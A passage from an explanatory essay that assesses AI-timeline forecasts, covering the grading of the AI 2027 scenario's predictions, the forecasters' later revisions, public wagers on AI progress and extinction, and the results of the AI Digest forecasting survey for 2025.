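| METR's 80% time horizon | A rising curve | Steady growth | 1.04x or 0.66x, depending on the curve |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
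| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising from an assumed starting value | Roughly the assumed starting value, at year's end | Far behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, perhaps without a larger single training run | Mostly on pace |

The entry on training runs is a guess, because companies say so little about their training. The group thought no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it could not rule one out.

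Besides its SWE-bench Verified prediction for mid-2025, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, a set of basic computer tasks. The best OSWorld score in early August was 60%, according to an annotation in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post. According to the same annotation, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench in a minimal setup. That is below the 72% from which the SWE-bench prediction started, so graders have to compare scores obtained in the same way.

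The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As *AI 2027* predicted for 2025, companies advertised agents as personal assistants but few people used them, while specialised coding agents began to change programming. The main error was about competition. The story puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group thought the real lead was two months at most. A reader pointed out another difference, which Kokotajlo said he had forgotten to mention. The story led people to expect companies to use their best models privately for months, but the public seemed to be getting the best coding agents within about a month.

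These verdicts are looser than the numerical ones. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 models could offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The AI Futures Project called this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels. A commenter on the group's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level, and that there was little evidence of AI helping novices in a real laboratory. Another asked how the descriptions of Agent-1, the story's late-2025 model, could be mostly right when the group's graph gave Agent-1 a far longer time horizon than any real system had.

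Some predictions were too easy to be much of a test. The group admitted that its description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025. Others were impossible to grade. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that a claim that a model is "aligned" cannot be shown false until something goes seriously wrong.

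### Choices that change the grade

The headline figure of 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. It averaged each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it was most uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, not about how much companies would buy. The reason is sensible, but the choice of method moves the start of takeoff by several months.

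The time-horizon graph published with *AI 2027* mistakenly showed a curve that did not match the group's own forecasting model. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model that fitted the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. A grader who holds forecasters to what they showed the public should use 0.66. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the reasoning behind the model was sound.

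Uplift is harder to grade because the group revised its estimate of the starting level. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR experiment found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. The group lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this lowers the grade. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x in nine months, and the group now thinks it actually rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. Measured from the original starting value, uplift gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, a pace of 17%. Measured from the revised one, it gained 0.20, a pace of 67%. The group used the original starting value, and its actual grade for uplift was also 17%. It told a surprised reader that this was arguably unfair to *AI 2027*.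 Both figures are useful, since the lower one reflects that AI was helping less than the group had thought, while the higher one measures how fast that help was growing.

The August check, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90%. Part of the improvement since February was real, but part came from changes to the list of predictions. The group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the very poor SWE-bench result, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly gone well. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but the August and February figures therefore do not measure the same thing.

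The largest error in August was about public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey the group used. Leaving this measure out would have raised the pace, and one team member conceded in the discussion of the update that doing so might have been better, since public awareness does not change how fast AI improves.

The story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up very well, but the next chapter, in which the Chinese government centralizes the country's AI projects and makes them a priority, did not. The group also doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached the level of security that the story gives its leading company. *AI 2027* was more accurate about how far Chinese models trail American ones, putting the gap at about six months when Epoch AI's capabilities index suggested about four.

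### How the group's own forecasts moved

When the scenario launched, Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer, while the team was still writing. The team's timelines lengthened further during 2025, when they also learned that AI coding tools had been less useful than they had assumed. In 2026 their forecasts for the Automated Coder moved earlier.

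| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while Lifland settled on 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more popular, and annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in early February. Yet in April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still reported to business readers that the forecasters had pushed back their AGI forecasts.

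In one of the April changes, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, it takes a little over six months to get from one year to three, so this judgement alone could account for about a third of the change in his median. People who were less impressed by the model would have had less reason to change their forecasts.

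Time horizons are a shaky basis for this kind of forecast, since nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to automating a software engineer's job. By August the group had added two other methods. Its favourite extends the trend in coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings:

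4.25 × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

The full version of the model also allows for AI speeding up its own development. The other new method does something similar with the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch's index.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three feed into one model with the same assumptions about future computing power and algorithms. The group also acknowledged that it could have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, although it had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, allowed extra time for problems the model might have missed. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

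The grading of *AI 2027* had surprisingly little to do with the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. Going from 65% to 75% brings the start of takeoff forward by four months, whereas his median for the Automated Coder moved by about two years. In August he counted the 75% figure as a fourth line of evidence and moved his forecast by only one month in response.

### The revision of November 2026

The next revision, on 10 November, was much larger. METR had just studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed that *AI 2027* reaches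 five months later. On this measure, which matters most for takeoff, 24 months of the scenario had taken 19 months, a pace about 1.26 times the scenario's.

The group now forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the forecasters expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

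They reached this view by comparing several quick calculations.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
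| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

The last method, which keeps only the runs that match, needs particular caution. Even with its most aggressive settings, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November, so the method relies on a small and unusual part of a model that has just made a bad prediction. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2x speed-up in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues called their search for the model's mistake highly preliminary and said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

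The width of METR's estimate also matters. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is about 1.2x, which would have surprised few people. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. From public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old rate. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might hold research back.

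Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the revision but not its full size. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were correcting forecasts they should have changed months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration all along.

The writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used different data, on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks there are messier than METR's, and AI can complete only much shorter ones. From June to October, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

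Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, while METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. They could also both be right if AI can speed up research a great deal while still failing at most long tasks. Comparable figures from all three companies would show whether either explanation holds.

### Does a pace so far predict the pace to come?

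The conversion into dates assumes that the pace stays constant. At the start of 2026, after nine months at 65%, the world had covered about 5.9 months of the scenario and had 15.1 months left before takeoff. If the pace had then risen to 100%, takeoff would have begun in April 2027, eight months before the method's date of December 2027. If it had fallen to 50%, takeoff would have begun in July 2028. The group's adjustment for slower growth in computing power covers one cause of such changes, but the November estimate suggests that it missed a larger cause that sped up the pace.

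Even a good forecaster should expect events to run a little behind a scenario like this. A scenario written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next leaves out most delays, because each step can take much longer than usual but only slightly less time. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each of which most often takes two months but takes three on average. The scenario lasts 20 months, but the real events should take about 30, so the expected pace is about 67% of the scenario's even if the forecaster was right about every step. A grade of 65% was therefore much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it sounds.

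The early parts of a story are also easier to predict than the late ones. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from the autumn of 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, but added that these were the easiest to verify. If four months of the story took about five months, events moved at 0.8 times the predicted pace. That estimate was too high, because scores on SWE-bench Verified were still below the predicted level at the end of the year.

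Newman raised a related objection in his spring 2026 review of the February grades. He argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of how useful AI is in practice, and that the most important part of the forecast, how much AI speeds up its own development, was graded at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied below the review that the 17% came mainly from the revised starting value, and that this speed-up had been rising about as fast as they expected. They added that the leading companies' revenue, which is closely tied to practical usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Newman accepted the point about the speed-up and corrected his review. He was less impressed by the revenue, which he thought was enormous for such a young technology but tiny compared with what he would expect from the benchmark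 scores.

Newman had also written that the explosive view of AI and its main rival "do not diverge" in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland answered that, taken literally, this would mean nobody could learn anything about the dispute before then. He expected plenty of evidence, but worried that people would fail to change their minds because none of it would be obviously decisive. Newman then changed the wording to "do not diverge much". Another reader thought *AI 2027* was two stories, one in which things carry on normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. This reader thought that success with the first was no evidence for the second.

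Early events can provide some evidence about the second half of the scenario, because the mechanism behind it is already at work in the first. In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of software research by the end of 2026, well before takeoff. Anyone who thinks bottlenecks outside the software will keep AI progress at its old pace should not expect that much acceleration, so observing it would count against their view. Good benchmark scores and large data centres would not count against it, because almost everyone expected those.

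People also worry that forecasters will be lenient when they grade their own predictions. The AI Futures Project published its predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can repeat the calculations, and its harsh grading of uplift does not suggest much leniency. In this case, the outside grader was more generous than the project. An author's interests can still affect which predictions stay on the list, as the August changes show.

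Other scenarios have had independent graders from the start. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It left four others open or ungraded. These verdicts don't measure how late a prediction is running, but the grader stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which the AI Futures Project has not done.

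Kokotajlo's 2021 sketch, "What 2026 Looks Like", has had the longest test. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and it is a large part of why people take *AI 2027* seriously. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that one of its social predictions was wrong, because AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The record supports his judgement about steady technical progress over five years. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, which the world had not reached by 2026.

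### What the end of 2026 can decide

In February the AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027. For takeoff to begin before the end of 2027, the world has to cover 21 months of the scenario in 33 months, which requires an average pace of at least 64% of the scenario's. The group's range at the time was 58 to 66%, so an error of a few points would have changed whether takeoff was on pace to begin by then.

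Several of the story's numerical predictions come due this month. The story predicts that by the end of 2026 the leading company will have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast. The 80% time horizon should be about three working weeks according to the model that accompanied the story, or about a year according to a path at the same speed in the group's newer model. A horizon of two months would be far above the first target and far below the second, and METR's current tasks are too short to measure a horizon of either length.

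## What have bets between the two sides settled?

The AI Futures Project chose which of its own predictions to grade and how to average them, whereas in a bet an opponent has to agree to the terms beforehand and the loser pays. Few people in this dispute have made bets with published terms, and only one of the best-known bets is over. The sceptics lost it and conceded years before the deadline.

### Seven milestones by 2026

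In April 2022 a post on the discussion forum LessWrong urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to pull "the short-timelines fire alarm". A week of new results, including Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, had alarmed its author. On the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quoted the post's central claim that AI had a better than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years.

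The post did not specify what such AI would be able to do, so nobody could have checked the claim cleanly when the time came. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study AI progress, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven events that people could check. Barnett later gave his opinion of each.

| Milestone | What had to happen | Barnett's view in hindsight |
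|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | AI averages above 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% does not show great skill |
| A huge training run | A company trains one model with more than 10^30 calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent | The existing trend would easily have got there in another 3.5 years |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | AI scores above 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
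| APPS, a set of programming problems | AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems with its first answer | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AI wins a gold medal | The expert he relied on may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| Household robot | It loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed | He still thought this one was hard |
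| Tesla's self-driving software | It makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

They offered to risk up to $1,000 on either of two bets. The first was at even odds, and they would win if no more than one of the seven events had happened by 1 January 2026. The second had the same condition but a deadline of 1 January 2030, and the opponent had to risk $3 for every $1 of theirs.

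Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the first bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 against Barnett's $500, which made sense only if he thought there was more than a 75% chance that at least two of the milestones would happen by 2030. Barnett needed only a chance above 25% that fewer than two would, and he said at the time that he would probably lose that bet.

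Some readers objected that these odds did not contradict the post, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to accept a bet that is profitable only if the chance of winning is above 50% or 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. Other readers thought the offer implied short timelines, because AI that could pass two of these tests by 2026 would be close to general intelligence. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy.

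The terms were also kinder to the short-timeline side than they look, because it needed only two of the seven. Suppose someone gives each milestone a 25% chance by 2026 and treats them as independent. The chance of at least two is then

1 − 0.75^7 − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75^6 = 56%

Someone can doubt every milestone on a list and still expect to lose an even bet that none will be met, if the milestones are independent. In practice the milestones were not independent, since better models tend to improve on several tests at once, and this lowers the chance that at least one is met. But a bettor who judges such a list one item at a time can easily misprice the bet.

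Barnett began to doubt within months that he would win. After Google's Minerva model got more than half of the MATH problems right in mid-2022, he lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. By November he expected to lose. He conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He did not think he had strictly lost yet, because GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He paid anyway because he thought that even a win would probably rest on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. A reader who checked the list about three years after the offer found that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had all been met, but the robot and Tesla milestones had not.

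### What the loss showed

Benchmark scores rose faster than Barnett and Besiroglu expected. Barnett attributed much of this to his choice of tests. After Minerva's result, he downloaded the MATH problems and found that many were simple exercises. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

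One of his opponents concluded instead that if older models could already have done much better with the right prompts, Barnett had been underestimating AI all along. The opponent offered a second bet at the same odds, with something harder in place of MATH. Barnett turned it down because he had been careless with the first list and did not want to do the research for a new one. Another reader thought Barnett was now too dismissive of MMLU, on which ordinary people average only about 35% and experts about 90%.

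Carelessness can't explain all of Barnett's errors, because careless errors should fall in both directions. In hindsight, he thought he had set the bar too low on six of the seven milestones and too high on none. That pattern suggests he was wrong about the pace of AI as well as about the tests.

He did shorten his timelines, though mostly for other reasons and before he conceded. In *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), published that December, he gave a median of 2047 and a mode of around 2035 for transformative AI, defined by the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. He had expected language models to have great trouble with long chains of reasoning, in which one wrong step ruins the answer, but ChatGPT persuaded him that this was no harder than other things they were already learning to do. He had also built a forecasting model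 whose median was 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He now thought it more plausible that AI would speed up AI research and that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He also expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years, down from 20, and gave some weight to the shortening of almost everyone else's timelines.

After Barnett conceded the bet, a reader argued that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, which would mean dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that the answer depended on the milestone. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median forecast had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. For AI that radically transforms human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation, wars and other setbacks to delay the second milestone until long after the first.

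His reply was reasonable, since people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2047 can both expect high exam scores early. The lost bet is strong evidence only against the view that AI would soon stop improving on such tests. The period covered by the original claim runs until April 2029. The post never defined "extremely dangerous", so the readers who already consider it vindicated have no agreed way to show that it is.

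### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus chose much harder tests for his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. At the end of 2024, the two agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on ten tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays, which had proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence equal to that of leading humans. Ordinary people can do some of the tasks, but only exceptional people can do others. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

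At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The two men said the odds reflected his strong confidence. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short, so we can infer almost nothing from his acceptance about how sceptical he is. Other forecasters were much less confident than Brundage. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 of them gave him a 17% chance of winning.

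A loss for Brundage would be strong evidence against the forecast of anyone who really was 91% sure he would win, but weaker evidence against short timelines in general, since many people who hold them would have refused the bet at these odds. Because the list includes work that only exceptional people can do, AI might automate many jobs and still miss the target. Brundage pays the same $20,000 whether AI manages seven tasks or none, so the judges' count would be more informative than the win or loss alone.

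The bet has almost thirteen months left to run. In September, Marcus (2026) returned to the ten tasks in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and argued that machines still struggle with much that clever people can usually do, such as not making things up. He also complained that Elon Musk had not responded to two offers of a million-dollar bet. Marcus made the first after Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. He made the second after Musk predicted in August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. A million dollars is trivial to Musk, so his silence is poor evidence of what he believes.

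### A bet on extinction, paid in advance

Ordinary bets do not work for people who think AI will probably kill everyone, because if they win, nobody will be alive to pay them. Even those who expect to survive may think money will matter much less once AI can do all the work. One solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky has to return Caplan's money, plus winnings, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

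In 2024 Greg Colbourn made a similar bet with Vasco Grilo. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year and wanted to raise money for animal charities. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

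The repayment is twice the stake, which seems to imply a 50% chance of extinction. But Grilo could have invested the money instead. He assumed that shares would return 5% a year above inflation for the 3.67 years of the bet, so the chance of repayment at which he breaks even is

€10,000 × 1.05^3.67 ÷ €20,000 = 60%

The terms therefore imply a 40% chance that Grilo is never repaid, whether because everyone is dead or because Colbourn fails to pay. If Grilo had expected to earn 10% a year above inflation elsewhere, the same terms would imply a 29% chance. Grilo thought extinction was almost impossible, and he expected to receive about 90% of the money after allowing for the risk that Colbourn would not pay.

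Colbourn thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to repay, so he expected to pay back €10,000 on average, the same amount PauseAI had received. Several critics still told him the bet was bad, because he could have borrowed the money. Owing double after 3.67 years is equivalent to paying interest of about 21% a year above inflation, whereas a €10,000 loan at 10% would have grown to only about €14,200. Extinction would cancel a bank loan as well as the bet, so even someone certain of doom would have no reason to choose the more expensive debt.

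Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no steady income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise, and he could lose his collateral if the market fell. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, and thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. But his main purpose was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. That is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but if people accept poor terms for publicity, outsiders can't use the terms to work out what they believe.

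Paying in advance also requires trust, because the sceptic wants to know that the money will still be there in 2028. The safest guarantee is for the other person to lock it away, but someone who can lock away €20,000 could donate €10,000 of it now without making a bet. Colbourn was willing to bet as much as $250,000 and considered using his house as security, but he heard that a court probably would not enforce the contract. Grilo mostly had to trust Colbourn's reputation. It helped that the money was going to a cause rather than to Colbourn himself.

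If humanity is still here at the end of 2027, Colbourn will lose the bet, but he gave that outcome about an even chance, so his view should lose only a moderate amount of credibility. The result also may not help test timelines, because AGI could arrive in 2027 and leave everyone alive, and he would then lose despite being right about the date.

### Why do so few people bet?

A person betting on a short timeline often has to be right about how the bet will be resolved as well as about AI. In early 2025 Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028. JBlack, a LessWrong user, imagined a case in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, works quietly on harder and harder tasks, and is not recognized until 2030. Grilo would have collected his winnings by then despite being badly wrong. Metaculus might also close, or someone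 might reword the question.

Each extra condition lowers the chance of winning. Suppose a bettor gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving by the deadline, an 80% chance of official recognition in time if it does, and a 95% chance that the question survives unchanged. The chance of winning is then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 53%. If there is also only an 80% chance that a winner gets paid in a world with superintelligence, the average result per dollar of an even bet is

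0.53 × 0.80 − 0.47 = −0.05

Somebody who is 70% sure of being right about AI should therefore refuse.

Grilo's answer was to set a later deadline. If a bettor has a 60% chance of winning by then and the same 80% chance of getting paid, the expected profit is 0.60 × 0.80 − 0.40, or 8 cents per dollar. He was also willing to cancel the bet if the criteria changed, unless both sides wanted to keep it. A later deadline solves the problem of slow recognition, but everyone has to wait longer for the answer. It also does not help people who think they would almost certainly never see the money, and Grilo accepted that no date would suit them.

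Written rules also don't cover every case. One person who wanted to join the 2030 bet against Barnett and Besiroglu asked to void it if the leading AI companies deliberately slowed down. Within a year, readers were discussing whether OpenAI had already slowed down by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it. The person who proposed the condition was unsure, because OpenAI had also built the model very quickly.

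Money set aside for a long bet can't earn a return elsewhere. Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 offer let an opponent risk $3,000 to win $1,000. An opponent who set the stake aside for the whole period would earn less than 4% a year even if certain to win, and one critic pointed out that a stock index fund should do better. Barnett and Besiroglu had anticipated part of this problem and offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

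Betting on a milestone that should come before money loses its value can help. One forum user with short timelines suggested that Grilo pay him $50,000 immediately and get $75,000 back if AI could not automate a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. The proposal assumed 4.5% interest. At that rate, $50,000 would grow to about $63,700 in five and a half years, so Grilo would break even with an 85% chance of repayment. But Grilo thought shares might return 10% a year, which would turn the $50,000 into about $84,500. He would then be worse off than if he had invested the money, even if repayment was certain. The stake was also too much of his savings. More importantly, he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031 but doubted that this would make the economy grow explosively, so the bet was on an event about which they hardly disagreed.

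Bets on AI's effects avoid that mistake, but causes other than AI can decide them. In May 2025 Grilo bet $2,000 against $1,000 from David Manheim, a superforecaster, that American unemployment would stay below 8%. Manheim needed only a one-in-three chance of winning to break even. He said he took the bet partly because of short AI timelines and partly because of pessimism about American economic policy, and an ordinary recession could win it for him. In 2026 another sceptic, the writer Freddie deBoer, challenged Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, to a bet over the next three years in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. DeBoer said a wager was the only way left to get anyone to take scepticism seriously.

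*AI 2027* comes with a standing offer to bet with people who disagree with it, but its team's 2025 workshop with Narayanan and Kapoor produced no near-term question to bet on.

Some sceptics suspect that bets are scarce because people with short timelines don't really believe what they say. A reader raised this possibility when hardly anyone took Barnett and Besiroglu's generous terms, and Grilo has suspected the same of those who decline his offers. Barnett's own explanation was that few people had noticed how weak his benchmarks were. One person who gave AI a 50% chance of passing a point of no return by 2030 said that extra money would be of little use, even if paid up front, because the work needed knowledge and capable people. This person proposed instead that someone with longer timelines act as if short ones were correct for five years, after which the two would switch.

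## How did surveys and forecasting panels do once their questions resolved?

Only a few people have bet on AI timelines, and they chose their own terms. With a survey, researchers can ask hundreds of people the same questions, most of whom would never bet, and compare their answers with what happened. Two such projects now have results. One mostly attracted people with short timelines, while the other includes experts whose median date for AGI is around 2050.

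### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, ran a survey asking people to forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, but four out of five of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

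| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
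| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where AI scored 20 points above the forecast. Judging by the respondents' written explanations, some did not extrapolate the trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would bring more scrutiny.

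The overall FrontierMath forecast was very accurate partly by luck, because the forecast combined errors in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but o3 scored about 19% on Epoch's tests, which were used to resolve the question.

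Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer about 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. But revenue grew about 4.8 times, so a correct starting figure would have removed only a small part of the error.

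The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the level of danger it assigned to its models in four areas. It raised three of them and dropped the fourth, persuasion, from its framework. The median respondent had given a 60% chance to the rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between each probability and the outcome, then take the average:

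(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

The median forecasts did no better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25 (lower is better). Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the wrong forecast on weapons had an identifiable cause. Respondents correctly doubted that AI would help experts invent new kinds of threat, but they did not expect it to give meaningful help to people with basic training, and that help was enough to reach the higher level.

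Epoch found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them later. On the five benchmarks, the short-timeline group had an average score of −0.014 and the other group 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

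The two groups did give different answers. On FrontierMath, for example, the people with short timelines expected more progress. But a long timeline doesn't require low forecasts for benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Good scores in 2025 would therefore be weak evidence against his view.

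AI Digest has run another survey for 2026. Its questions concern the end of the year, so nobody can score it properly yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

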